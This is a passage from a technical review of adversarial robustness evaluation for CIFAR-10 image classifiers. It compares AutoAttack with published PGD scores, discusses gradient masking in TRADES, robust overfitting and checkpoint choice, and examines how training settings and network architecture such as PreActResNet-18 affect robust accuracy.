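| Network | Budget | Published | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
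|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon et al. | 8/255 | 62.5 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| Alayrac et al. | 8/255 | 56.30 | 60.17 | 56.27 | 56.81 | 66.37 | 56.03 |
| Rice et al. | 8/255 | 58 | 57.00 | 53.43 | 53.83 | 61.37 | 53.42 |
| Zhang et al. (TRADES) | 0.031 | 56.43 | 55.28 | 53.10 | 53.45 | 59.43 | 53.08 |
| Qin et al. | 8/255 | 52.81 | 55.70 | 52.85 | 53.28 | 60.01 | 52.84 |
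| Madry et al. | 8/255 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Zhang and Xu | 8/255 | 68.7 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 |
| Wang and Zhang | 8/255 | 66.9 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| Xiao et al. | 0.031 | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Pang et al. | 8/255 | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |

The score moved by less than 6 points for 18 of the 28 networks and fell by more than 11 for the other ten. Zhang and Xu's network had the highest published score, 68.7%, but did worse under AutoAttack than Madry et al.'s 2017 network. The published figure is close to its score under APGD-CE, which suggests that the original evaluation depended on a loss that didn't work on this network.

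Comparisons within the more reliable group can also be misleading. Rice et al. published a score of 58%, ahead of Alayrac et al.'s 56.30%, but under AutoAttack Rice et al.'s network scores 2.6 points lower than Alayrac et al.'s. Subtracting a constant from every PGD score can't correct for this, because the drop differs between networks. The only network whose score barely changed, from Qin et al., was originally tested with a PGD variant using 180 restarts and 200 iterations, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

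### Overestimated robustness in TRADES

Some masking arises by accident, and only in some training runs. TRADES, which Zhang et al. introduced in 2019, is one of the most common alternatives to Madry et al.'s method. It trains on the sum of two terms:

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x), f(x')\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the network's predictions on the perturbed image differ from those on the clean one, and β weights this difference.

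Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained 18-layer residual networks with TRADES at 8/255, changing only the random seed between runs. Most of their experiments used CIFAR-100, which has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. With β = 3 and batches of 256 images, one ordinary run scored 24.41% under PGD-10 and 20.27% under AutoAttack. Another run with identical settings scored higher under PGD-10, at 28.72%, but only about half as high under AutoAttack, at 10.42%.

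Square Attack exposed the problem. Used alone, it reduced the second network to 12.15%, whereas each of AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks left about 19%. Li and colleagues therefore labelled a run unstable if its PGD-10 accuracy was at least 8 points above its Square accuracy. They also tracked a measure of how far an attack is from finishing its search:

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k) = \max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} \big\langle x' - x^k,\ \nabla_x L(x^k) \big\rangle$$

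This measure uses the local slope at the attack's final point $x^k$ to estimate how much higher the loss could be elsewhere in the ball. A value near zero means the attack has converged. In unstable runs, the value rose sharply while PGD-10 accuracy barely changed, and plots of the loss around test images became jagged.

Their explanation centres on the KL term. The training attack pushes the clean and perturbed predictions apart and the weight update pulls them back together, but neither step uses the correct label. A network can reduce this term by making its predictions hard for that particular attack to change, even if it is no more robust. In unstable runs, the gradient of the KL term spiked while that of the cross-entropy term stayed fairly steady, and accuracy on perturbed training images sometimes rose above accuracy on clean ones. These observations fit the explanation but don't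 rule out others.

On CIFAR-100, 7 of 10 runs at the default settings were unstable, and accuracy was lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-10 by an average of 14.7 points in unstable runs and 4.3 points in regular ones. Smaller β, smaller batches and higher learning rates made instability more likely. With β = 1 and a learning rate that dropped during training, all three runs failed, averaging 28.8% accuracy under PGD-10 and 4.8% under AutoAttack.

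CIFAR-10 was much less affected. One run in six was unstable at β = 1, and none in six at β = 3 or β = 6. Six runs are too few to rule out a rare failure, since a failure rate of one in ten would still produce six clean runs about half the time. The risk is greater for anyone who trains several networks and keeps the one with the best PGD-10 score, because this tends to select masked networks. Li and colleagues' fix is to add random noise to the first ten batches of the next epoch (one pass through the training data) whenever FOSC gets too high. This brought the average gap back to 4.5 points.

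### The limits of AutoAttack

*Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) puts the time to test the two top CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench with AutoAttack at 114.6 and 177.0 hours on a single V100 graphics processor. On another leading network, Square Attack alone averaged 3,873 forward passes per image and left 74.05% accuracy. Targeted APGD-DLR needed 649 passes and left 67.78%, almost the same as the full AutoAttack suite's 67.73%.

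Researchers with less computing power run reduced versions of AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, uses 40 steps instead of the standard 100, and tests on 2,500 images, a quarter of the test set. Sampling alone then gives a standard error of about one percentage point, so small differences from full AutoAttack scores mean little. Leaving out attacks is harmless on some networks. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* reports that FAB and Square found no adversarial examples on its networks that the two APGD attacks had missed. On other networks, such as Li and colleagues' unstable TRADES networks, dropping Square to save time can inflate robust accuracy.

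AutoAttack can overestimate robustness because none of its attacks adapts to the defence. It left 18.50% accuracy on Xiao et al.'s k-winners-take-all network at a budget of 0.031, while Tramèr et al.'s attack, tailored to that defence, left 0.16% at 8/255. The two teams may have tested different versions of the defence, so the choice of attack may not explain the whole gap.

The standard version of AutoAttack is not designed for random defences. Croce and Hein adapted it for them by averaging 20 gradients per step and dropping FAB, whose adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can stop them from fooling the classifier. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025), whose defence tries to remove perturbations before classification, supplements AutoAttack with 200-step PGD that averages over 20 random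 samples.

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack only as a minimum test. This answers the complaint about its fixed design if authors also try an attack of their own, but less so when a leaderboard or paper treats the AutoAttack score as final.

### Constraint relaxation and other alternatives

*AttackBench* (2025) compared more than 100 implementations of gradient-based attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks and found that only a few outperformed the rest. It recommends testing new defences with attacks other than the usual ones.

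The constraint-relaxation (CR) attack of Pan and colleagues temporarily lets the perturbation exceed the budget. It pushes the image towards a few of the most likely wrong classes in turn, with up to 150 steps for each. At a budget of 8, the first 30 steps have size 4. For ten of these steps the perturbation may grow to 12. The limit then returns to 8, tightens to 4 for a single step to help the search if it is stuck, and returns to 8 again. The step size halves every 30 steps, and the extra allowance shrinks with it. At every step the attack also clips a copy of the image to the true budget and tests that copy, so any adversarial example it reports is within the budget.

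On 54 of 60 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, the CR attack gave a lower accuracy than AutoAttack, with 46 times fewer forward passes on average. The differences in accuracy are small. On the top-ranked network, accuracy was 73.71% under AutoAttack and 73.59% under the CR attack, and most other differences were a tenth or two of a percentage point. They don't seem to be due to chance, since on one network the CR attack broke 18 images that AutoAttack had missed, and 100 more AutoAttack runs with different seeds never broke ten of them. Without the relaxation, the CR attack roughly tied with AutoAttack on the three leading networks, so the relaxation accounts for the slightly lower scores, and the reduction in forward passes comes mainly from the rest of the design.

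RobustBench networks have already been tested with AutoAttack, which makes them an easy test for an attack that relies entirely on gradients. Pan and Yao (2026) ran the CR attack and AutoAttack on newly trained CIFAR-10 networks in *FastAT Benchmark*, where even PGD-10 and AutoAttack sometimes rank methods differently. For most methods, the CR attack and AutoAttack agreed to within about a tenth of a point. The exception was ELLE, a single-step training method that encourages the loss to behave linearly near each image. Its three runs averaged 47.19% accuracy under PGD-50, 39.77% under the CR attack and 32.46% under AutoAttack, and the results varied widely between runs.

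Those averages and spreads would fit two normal runs and one that collapsed. If so, the collapsed network scored about 37% under PGD-50, 25% under the CR attack and 3% under AutoAttack. Square Attack probably explains the drop from 25% to 3%, though Pan and Yao don't break the AutoAttack score down by component. The CR attack takes less computation than AutoAttack and can replace it on networks known to have usable gradients, but a tester still needs a gradient-free attack to find out whether a new network has them.

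## Training schedules and settings that move robust accuracy

Some gains at 8/255 remain under a stronger attack. Under AutoAttack, Zhang et al.'s TRADES network scored 53.08% and Madry et al.'s 2017 network scored 44.04%, a nine-point lead for TRADES. However, the two groups had also trained their networks for different lengths of time. Later experiments with more closely matched settings put the advantage of TRADES at about two points. Changing the weight decay, a routine setting, can make a larger difference than that.

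### TRADES and its reported gain

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into two parts. A network can misclassify the clean image, which counts towards the natural error. Or it can classify the clean image correctly but have a decision boundary somewhere inside the ball, which counts towards the boundary error:

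$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

Reducing natural error can increase the error that an attacker adds. In a toy example, the inputs are points on a line and the correct label flips at intervals of ε. A classifier that follows the labels exactly has no natural error, but an attacker who can move any point by ε can always push it across a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere is wrong half the time, but an attacker can't change its answer, so its natural and robust errors are both 50%.

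TRADES uses the ordinary loss on the clean image to reduce the natural error and the KL term to reduce the boundary error. Unlike the loss in PGD-AT, the KL term and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, so the search for a damaging perturbation has to start from a slightly noisy copy.

The weight β (1/λ in the TRADES paper) sets the balance between the two terms. On an 18-layer residual network, raising β from 1 to 5 increased accuracy under PGD-20 from 44.68% to 50.64% and lowered clean accuracy from 87.01% to 81.72%. A TRADES score is therefore hard to interpret without the value of β.

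For their main CIFAR-10 result, Zhang and colleagues trained a WRN-34-10 at a budget of 0.031. With β = 6, the model reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% accuracy under PGD-20. They compared the PGD-20 figure with the 47.04% that Madry et al. had published, which was 9.6 points lower.

### Early stopping and robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues trained a wide residual network with PGD-AT for 200 epochs. They started the learning rate at 0.1 and divided it by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy fell from 56.8% shortly after the first learning-rate cut to an average of 48.6% over the last five epochs.

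They named this robust overfitting. As robust test error rose, the network kept improving on perturbed training images, and its error on clean test images fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%. Someone who watched only the training loss and clean accuracy would have seen no reason to stop. In ordinary image classification, there usually is no reason to stop, because test performance tends to keep improving as training continues.

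Early stopping was enough for plain PGD-AT to match TRADES. The 56.61% robust accuracy of TRADES corresponds to a robust error of 43.4%. Using the same PGD-20 attack as TRADES, Rice and colleagues measured a robust error of 42.3% at the best checkpoint of plain PGD-AT. The 43.2% above comes from their own, slightly stronger version of PGD.

Rice and colleagues also ran the public TRADES code to the end of the 200-epoch schedule. Its robust error was 44.1% at the best checkpoint (45.0% under the stronger attack) and 50.6% at the end. Zhang et al.'s paper describes 100 epochs of training, but the code stops after 76, one epoch after its first learning-rate drop. When Rice and colleagues trained for all 100 epochs, the checkpoint just after that drop was the best. Zhang et al. had therefore compared an early-stopped TRADES network with a PGD-AT network trained to the end.

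The two methods are not exactly matched. Rice et al. describe the shared architecture as WRN-28-10, while Zhang et al. list WRN-34-10. Rice et al. also used a larger weight decay than either Zhang et al. or Madry et al., which probably helps explain why even their fully overfitted network reached 48.6% accuracy, compared with 47.04% for the public challenge network.

Robust overfitting also occurs on datasets other than CIFAR-10. Between the best checkpoint and the end of training, robust error rose by 6.7 points on CIFAR-100 and by 6.6 on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, both at 8/255. On ImageNet at 4/255 it rose by 22.8 points, although the results varied a lot between epochs. On CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget, it rose by only 2.7 points.

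Rice and colleagues tried several ways of lowering the learning rate on a PreActResNet-18, including gradual, linear, cosine and cyclic schedules. All of them still led to robust overfitting, and none had a best checkpoint as good as the one from the abrupt drop. Early stopping removes only part of the schedule's effect, because the best checkpoint also depends on the learning rates before and after the drop. Its robust error was 46.7% with the default values, 51.0% when training started at a learning rate of 0.5 instead of 0.1, and 49.3% when the rate dropped to 0.05 instead of 0.01.

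### Which checkpoint the authors report

A training run saves a checkpoint of the network after every epoch, and authors have to choose one. They can take the last checkpoint or the one with the best robust accuracy, measured on either the test set or images held out from training.

Choosing a checkpoint on the test set is improper because the reported error is then the lowest of many noisy measurements, so it tends to be too low. In practice the bias can be small. With the PreActResNet-18, Rice and colleagues found a robust test error of 46.7% when they chose the checkpoint on the test set and 46.9% when they chose it on 1,000 held-out training images.

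Choosing the checkpoint with the best robust test accuracy should bias results more when that accuracy varies widely between epochs. In an experiment with additional unlabelled images, robust test error varied over a range of almost 10 points even after training had converged. The best checkpoint's score in such a run is partly luck, and the only safe way to choose a checkpoint is with a held-out set.

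Choosing between the best and the last checkpoint makes a much bigger difference. In the 200-epoch run, the best checkpoint's robust accuracy was 8.2 points higher than the last's, so a paper that compares the best checkpoint of a new method with the last checkpoint of PGD-AT could report a large gain even if the new method doesn't improve robustness.

The choice of checkpoint also affects whether a method seems to reduce overfitting. Rice and colleagues tested cutout, which blanks out part of each training image, and mixup, which trains on blends of two images. At the end of training, robust error was 48.8% with cutout and 49.1% with mixup, both worse than with early stopping alone. At their best checkpoints, the errors were 46.7% and 46.3%, practically the same as with early stopping alone. The two methods may still help someone who uses the last checkpoint. Only the additional images clearly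 improved results when combined with early stopping.

Which network counts as "best" also depends on the attack used to choose it. Researchers commonly use PGD-10, which needs far less compute than AutoAttack but can favour a network that masks its gradients, as with the unstable TRADES runs.

### Inconsistent settings in 21 papers

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, collected the CIFAR-10 training settings of 21 methods from papers and code. Training lasted from 30 to 300 epochs, batches held from 32 to 256 images, and starting learning rates ran from 0.01 to 0.3. Nine methods used a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴, eight used 5 × 10⁻⁴ and four used 1 × 10⁻⁴. Only TRADES and Rice et al. stopped training early. The previous section gave AutoAttack scores for networks from these seven papers:

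| Method | Epochs | Learning-rate drops (epoch) | Batch size | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry et al. | 200 | 100, 150 | 128 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Zhang et al. (TRADES) | 76 | 75 | 128 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Qin et al. | 110 | 100, 105 | 256 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Carmon et al. | 100 | gradual (cosine) | 256 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Alayrac et al. | 64 | 38, 46, 51 | 128 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Atzmon et al. | 100 | 50 | 32 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
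| Rice et al. | 200 | 100, 150 | 128 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |

Using AutoAttack on all seven made the test uniform but left these differences in place.

Pang and colleagues then changed one setting at a time from a baseline of PGD-AT for 110 epochs, with learning-rate drops at epochs 100 and 105, batches of 128 and a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴. They reported the checkpoint with the best accuracy under PGD-10.

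### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update, which discourages large weights. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, the shrinkage is 0.005% per update. On a WRN-34-10, the three values in common use gave these results:

| Weight decay | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
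| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

Changing the weight decay raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 5.8 points but hardly changed clean accuracy. Someone who tuned the weight decay on clean images would have had no reason to prefer one value over another.

Smaller weight decay values make the network learn faster at first but also overfit sooner, so waiting until epoch 100 to lower the learning rate might put them at a disadvantage. Pang and colleagues tested this by moving the learning-rate drops to epochs 40 and 45 for the two smaller values, just before overfitting began. Clean accuracy was then the same as with 5 × 10⁻⁴, but robust accuracy was still lower. Their plots suggest that the larger value leaves more distance between the images and the decision boundary.

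Weight decay had a similar effect on TRADES. Raising it from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ increased AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 from 51.54% to 53.80% on a WRN-34-10, and from 50.59% to 54.39% on the wider WRN-34-20. The 54.39% was higher than the score of any method without extra data on the AutoAttack leaderboard at the time, including several newer than TRADES.

These experiments also allow a fairer comparison of TRADES and PGD-AT, because they include six pairs of wide networks matched on architecture, weight decay and batch-normalisation mode (a setting explained below). In all six pairs, TRADES had higher accuracy under AutoAttack, by 1.0 to 2.2 points. Its clean accuracy was 1.1 to 2.2 points lower. TRADES therefore seems to trade clean accuracy for some robustness, as Zhang et al. intended, but most of its original nine-point lead had other causes.

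### Batch size, optimiser and label smoothing

The effect of batch size depends on whether the learning rate changes with it. With the learning rate fixed at 0.1, a WRN-34-10 had 56.60% accuracy under PGD-10 with batches of 128 and only 50.17% with batches of 512. Larger batches mean fewer updates in the same number of epochs. When Pang and colleagues raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, accuracy with batches of 512 rose to 55.49%, so most of the six-point loss came from the learning rate rather than the batch size itself.

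The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, had a similarly large effect. Stochastic gradient descent with momentum, the usual choice, gave 52.19% accuracy under AutoAttack, and three variants of it came within about half a point. Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, gave 46.52%, and its variant AdamW gave 45.79%. But Pang and colleagues ran both with a starting learning rate of 0.0001 and drops at fixed epochs, and other learning rates or schedules might have narrowed the gap.

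Label smoothing brings smaller gains. It moves some of the target probability from the correct class to the others, so training doesn't push the network towards complete certainty. A smoothing factor of 0.2 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.19% to 53.00%, without reducing clean accuracy.

More label smoothing can raise a network's measured robust accuracy under some attacks but not others. Pang and colleagues attacked an 18-layer residual network with 1,000-step PGD and ten restarts. Compared with no smoothing, a smoothing of 0.4 raised accuracy by 0.65 points when the attack used cross-entropy loss but lowered it by 0.11 points when the attack used a loss based on the margin between logits. They therefore recommend careful testing whenever a method includes label smoothing.

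Pang and colleagues found that warming up either the learning rate or the perturbation budget over the first 10 to 20 epochs left AutoAttack accuracy within half a point of the default.

### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network by their mean and variance. In train mode it takes these statistics from the current batch and also updates a running average, which the network uses at test time. In eval mode it uses the running average. Adversarial training can generate its examples in either mode, and papers rarely draw attention to the choice. Madry et al. and Rice et al. used train mode, while Zhang et al. used eval mode.

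Pang and colleagues compared train and eval mode for generating adversarial examples on six architectures. Switching from train to eval mode raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed AutoAttack accuracy by at most 0.34 points in either direction. They recommend eval mode because, in train mode, every intermediate step of the attack feeds into the running average, which then no longer reflects the finished adversarial examples.

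Batch normalisation can matter far more when training mixes clean and perturbed images. In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) weighted the two equally in the loss. With one shared set of normalisation layers, a ResNet-18 had 49.75% accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255 but only 7.03% under AutoAttack. With separate layers for clean and perturbed images, using the latter at test time, it had 51.33% under PGD-10 and 46.19% under AutoAttack, so PGD-10 alone would barely have shown the difference.

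### Easing the training attack

A similar but smaller discrepancy appears when the training attack is too weak. Friendly adversarial training, a method from 2020, stops a PGD attack early, soon after the network misclassifies the image. The number of extra steps it allows after the misclassification grows during training.

On a WRN-34-10, one version of this raised clean accuracy from 86.07% to 88.81%. Accuracy under PGD-10 hardly changed, going from 56.60% to 56.41%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 52.19% to 49.81%. Pang and colleagues tried three versions on each of two architectures, and AutoAttack accuracy fell by between 1.9 and 2.8 points every time. A paper that tested only with PGD-10 could have presented the best of these as a gain of nearly three points in clean accuracy with almost no loss of robustness, but under AutoAttack it looks like an ordinary tradeoff between the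 two.

### Weight averaging

Weight averaging is another remedy for robust overfitting. Pang and colleagues didn't test it themselves but point to experiments by Gowal et al. The training program keeps a second copy of the weights and moves it a little towards the current weights after every update:

$$\bar\theta_t = \tau\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1 - \tau)\,\theta_t$$

Training updates θ as usual, and the reported results come from testing the averaged weights $\bar\theta$. With τ = 0.999, the average covers roughly the last 1,000 updates, or about two and a half epochs of CIFAR-10 in batches of 128.

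The weights keep moving late in training, partly because each batch of adversarial examples pulls them in its own direction. An average cancels much of this movement. Suppose that the loss curves upwards, like the inside of a bowl, across the region where the weights wander. The loss at the average position is then no higher than the average of the losses at the separate positions:

$$L(\bar\theta) \le \text{average of } L(\theta_t)$$

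If the loss on perturbed test images also has this shape, averaging lowers robust test error as well. In the usual explanation, averaged weights also tend to lie in a flatter part of the loss surface. The loss surface for test images differs somewhat from the one for training images, and this mismatch increases test loss less where the surface is flat. Robust overfitting is a growing gap between training and test performance, so weights that are less sensitive to the mismatch should overfit less.

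This reasoning is limited because the loss of a neural network is not bowl-shaped overall, and an average of overfitted weights can still be overfitted. On a 200-epoch schedule with τ = 0.999, the average soon contains almost nothing from before the first learning-rate drop. With τ = 0.9999, it covers about 26 epochs and reacts more slowly, which delays overfitting but also retains less accurate weights from before the drop. Averaging can therefore reduce the difference between the best and the last checkpoint, but the choice between them still matters on a long schedule. When only one of two methods uses averaging, it may account for part of any difference in their scores.

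### Schedules in recent papers

Three papers from 2024 to 2026 suggest that training practice has become more uniform, though they are too few to show how common each setting is. All three use a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and a starting learning rate of 0.1. The 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues explicitly adopts the settings that Pang et al. recommended and trains for 110 epochs, with learning rate drops at epochs 100 and 105.

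*Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 110-epoch schedule to compare mainly single-step methods on ResNet-18. It reports results for both the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy and the last one, and on CIFAR-10 the two are close. Under PGD-10, the paper's own method reached 60.44% at its best checkpoint and 59.70% at its last, while MART, an older 10-step method, reached 54.83% and 54.38%.

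These differences are much smaller than the 8.2 points in Rice et al.'s experiment. The shorter schedule probably explains much of this, since it ends 10 epochs after the first learning-rate drop, while the older one ran for 100 epochs after it. But the same 110-epoch schedule did not prevent a large drop on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, where MART fell from 20.93% at its best checkpoint to 12.36% at the end.

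Zhao and colleagues' results also show how much a comparison between methods depends on the attack used. At the best checkpoints on CIFAR-10, their method was four points ahead under PGD-10 of TDAT, the strongest earlier single-step method by that measure. Under AutoAttack, the two scored 48.08% and 48.06%.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 training epochs with learning-rate drops at epochs 75 and 90, as in earlier papers on the same kind of method. Its main tables give one result per method. The added module raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained with PGD-AT from 44.28% to 47.28%. Plain PGD-AT on a ResNet-18 had already reached 48.51% in Pang et al.'s experiments.

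The module may still help, because Gonçalves and colleagues compared it with a baseline under their own settings. But both papers used the same weight decay, batch size, starting learning rate and training attack, so something else must explain that baseline's lower robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy was 85.04%, against 82.52% in Pang et al.'s experiments. Robust overfitting would produce higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy, so a later checkpoint could explain the results, as could differences in the schedule or the code.

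### Can one recipe be fair to every method?

Many of these problems would disappear if everyone trained with the same settings, but any fixed choice of settings suits some methods better than others. Pang et al. based their recommendations mainly on experiments with PGD-AT, so they probably don't suit other methods equally well.

Pang and colleagues' own results give the objection some support. They tried several activation functions, the simple non-linear operations between a network's layers. Four of them, including ELU and tanh, did much worse with the standard weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, so they used a tenth of that value for those four. A benchmark that fixed weight decay at the standard value would have underrated these four functions.

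The same change can also help one training method more than another. Increasing the weight decay from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ on a WRN-34-10 raised PGD-AT's accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.5 points, but that of FastAT, a single-step method, by only 1.1. PGD-AT's lead grew from 5.7 to 8.1 points. FastAT may have gained less because it ran for only 15 epochs, but a benchmark would still have to choose one of the two values.

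A fixed schedule raises a similar problem for methods meant to prevent robust overfitting. Such a method appears useless if training stops shortly after the first learning-rate drop, when there is little overfitting to prevent, but it may look like a major advance if training continues for another hundred epochs and the baseline is not stopped early.

Letting authors choose settings for each method can also make comparisons unfair, because they have much more reason to tune a new method thoroughly than to tune its competitors. If they also judge each attempt on the test set, simply making more attempts will tend to produce a better score. Pang and colleagues accept either approach, as long as authors tune on a validation set or follow a well-tested setup.

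The most convincing comparison would first run every method with one common recipe, then give each the same number of tuning runs, judged on held-out images. If the methods rank in the same order both times, the settings probably don't explain the ranking. If the order changes, the result holds only for the settings that produced it, and the paper should report it that way.

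## PreActResNet-18 and the effect of network architecture

Papers on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 often use an 18-layer residual network, a much larger wide residual network, or both. When Pang and colleagues trained both with the same recipe, the larger one, WRN-34-10, scored 3.7 points higher under AutoAttack. In their matched experiments, TRADES beat PGD-AT by only one to two points, so a comparison that mixes the two networks can easily hide a real difference between methods or create a false one.

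### Residual blocks and the pre-activation order

A residual network is a chain of blocks. Each block computes a correction to its input and adds it on:

$$y = x + F(x)$$

In the 18-layer networks, $F$ contains two convolutions, layers that compute each output value from a small patch of the input. If changing the input wouldn't help, a block can make $F(x)$ close to zero and pass the input on almost unchanged. This makes deep networks easier to train, because adding a block doesn't have to make the network worse.

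He, Zhang, Ren and Sun published two versions of the block. In the 2015 version, normalisation follows each convolution. ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, comes after the first normalisation and again after the addition, so the block's output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + F(x))$. The 2016 version is called pre-activation because normalisation and ReLU come before each convolution. Nothing follows the addition, so the input to a later block is an earlier block's input plus all the corrections in between, except where one of the few blocks that change the size of the signal intervenes.

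PreActResNet-18 uses the 2016 blocks. It has one convolution at the start, eight blocks with two convolutions each, and a final layer that computes the class scores, which makes 18 layers. The blocks come in four pairs with 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels. Each channel is a grid of values, and the grids shrink from 32 by 32 in the first pair to 4 by 4 in the last. ResNet-18 has the same layout with the 2015 blocks. Both have about 11.17 million parameters, with a difference of fewer than 3,000, all in the normalisation layers.

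Wide residual networks also use the pre-activation order, but they have three groups of blocks, with 16, 32 and 64 channels multiplied by a width factor. WRN-34-10 has a width factor of 10, so its groups have 160, 320 and 640 channels. A network with n blocks per group has 6n + 4 layers, so five blocks per group give 34 layers and four give 28. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights, because a convolution needs weights for every pair of input and output channels.

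Gonçalves and colleagues count 46.16 million parameters in WRN-34-10, about four times as many as in ResNet-18. WRN-34-10 uses about 12 times as many operations per image, 6.66 billion against 0.56 billion. The gap in operations is larger because both networks have most of their weights in the last group of blocks, where WRN-34-10 applies each weight at 64 positions and ResNet-18 at 16.

Training PreActResNet-18 against PGD-10 for 110 epochs took about ten hours in early 2020, including a test after every epoch. If the time grew in proportion to the number of operations, the same run on WRN-34-10 would take five days.

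### How PreActResNet-18 became the small default

Rice and colleagues trained more than 75 networks for their study of robust overfitting. They tested remedies for overfitting on a single GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card, and used two cards for a wide network. They chose PreActResNet-18 as their main network because it was large enough to show the overfitting. They switched to a wide network for the comparison with TRADES.

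The same three researchers had already used PreActResNet-18 in their work on fast adversarial training, and later papers on single-step methods built on that setup. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) still follow it in *SORA*. They test their method on several architectures, listing ResNet and PreActResNet separately, but use PreActResNet-18 to compare training time and memory and to measure what each part of the method contributes.

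Papers don't always distinguish PreActResNet-18 from ResNet-18 by name. In an appendix, Rice and colleagues introduce the pre-activation network by its full name and then call it "ResNet18". Pang and colleagues report results for "ResNet-18", but they adapted their code from Rice et al.'s and took their architectures from a public collection that includes both versions, so readers can't tell from the name alone which one they trained. A published parameter count doesn't help either, since both versions round to 11.17 million.

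Confusing PreActResNet-18 with ResNet-18 probably has little effect on scores. Under PGD-10, Rice et al.'s best PreActResNet-18 checkpoint had 53.3% accuracy and Pang et al.'s "ResNet-18" had 53.58%, with the same batch size, weight decay and starting learning rate. Either the two groups trained the same network, or the two versions seem to perform about equally well.

### Why robustness needs capacity

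Mądry and colleagues argued that a model needs much more capacity, meaning the ability to represent complicated decision boundaries, to resist strong attacks than to classify clean images. They illustrated this with points from two classes that a straight line can separate. If each point becomes a square, the shape of an L-infinity ball in two dimensions, the line cuts through some of the squares, so the boundary has to bend to avoid them all.

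A larger budget enlarges the ball around each image and leaves the decision boundary less room. Suppose two images from different classes differ by 40 steps in the colour value where they differ most. At ε = 8, the attacker's ranges for that value are 24 steps apart. At ε = 16 the gap is 8 steps, and at ε = 20 the balls touch, so no classifier can be right everywhere in both. Different pairs of images leave gaps in different places, and the boundary has to pass through all of them.

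Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of capacity on MNIST by repeatedly doubling the size of a small network that began with two filters in its first layer, four in its second and 64 hidden units. On CIFAR-10 they compared two widths at ε = 8. The adversarial loss after PGD training fell as capacity grew. Extra capacity also made networks trained only on clean images more robust, but only against one-step attacks, and the effect was stronger at smaller budgets.

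Small networks trained against PGD could predict the same class for every image, even when ordinary training could make them accurate. This can be the best solution to the min-max objective that a small network can reach. A network that gives each of ten equally common classes a probability of 1/10 has a loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.3 on every image, and no attacker can raise it. If a small network can't get its worst-case loss below 2.3 by using the image, it can't improve on giving this same output every time.

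Neither CIFAR-10 network failed in this way. The narrower one, with 16, 32 and 64 channels, has just under half a million parameters, about a hundredth as many as the wide one, but its accuracy under PGD-20 was only 2.1 points lower.

That difference is surprisingly small. Robust overfitting may have limited the wide network's results, because Mądry and colleagues did not stop training early. Rice and colleagues later found that larger networks can be more prone to robust overfitting on a short schedule. When they used the 100-epoch schedule from the TRADES paper, their wide network overfitted but PreActResNet-18 did not.

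The argument about capacity also doesn't establish how large a network a given budget requires, because that depends on the data. On MNIST, Mądry et al.'s network withstood most attacks with just two convolutional layers, even at the much larger budget used there.

Rice and colleagues tested width more cleanly, because they trained wide residual networks of different widths with the same settings and reported both the best and the final checkpoints. Doubling the width factor from 10 to 20, the largest that fitted on their hardware, raised accuracy under PGD-10 from 56.8% to 58.2% at the best checkpoint and from 48.6% to 51.2% at the final checkpoint. The choice of checkpoint mattered more than width, since the wider network at the end of training was 5.6 points less accurate than the narrower one at its best.

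### The gap between networks under one recipe

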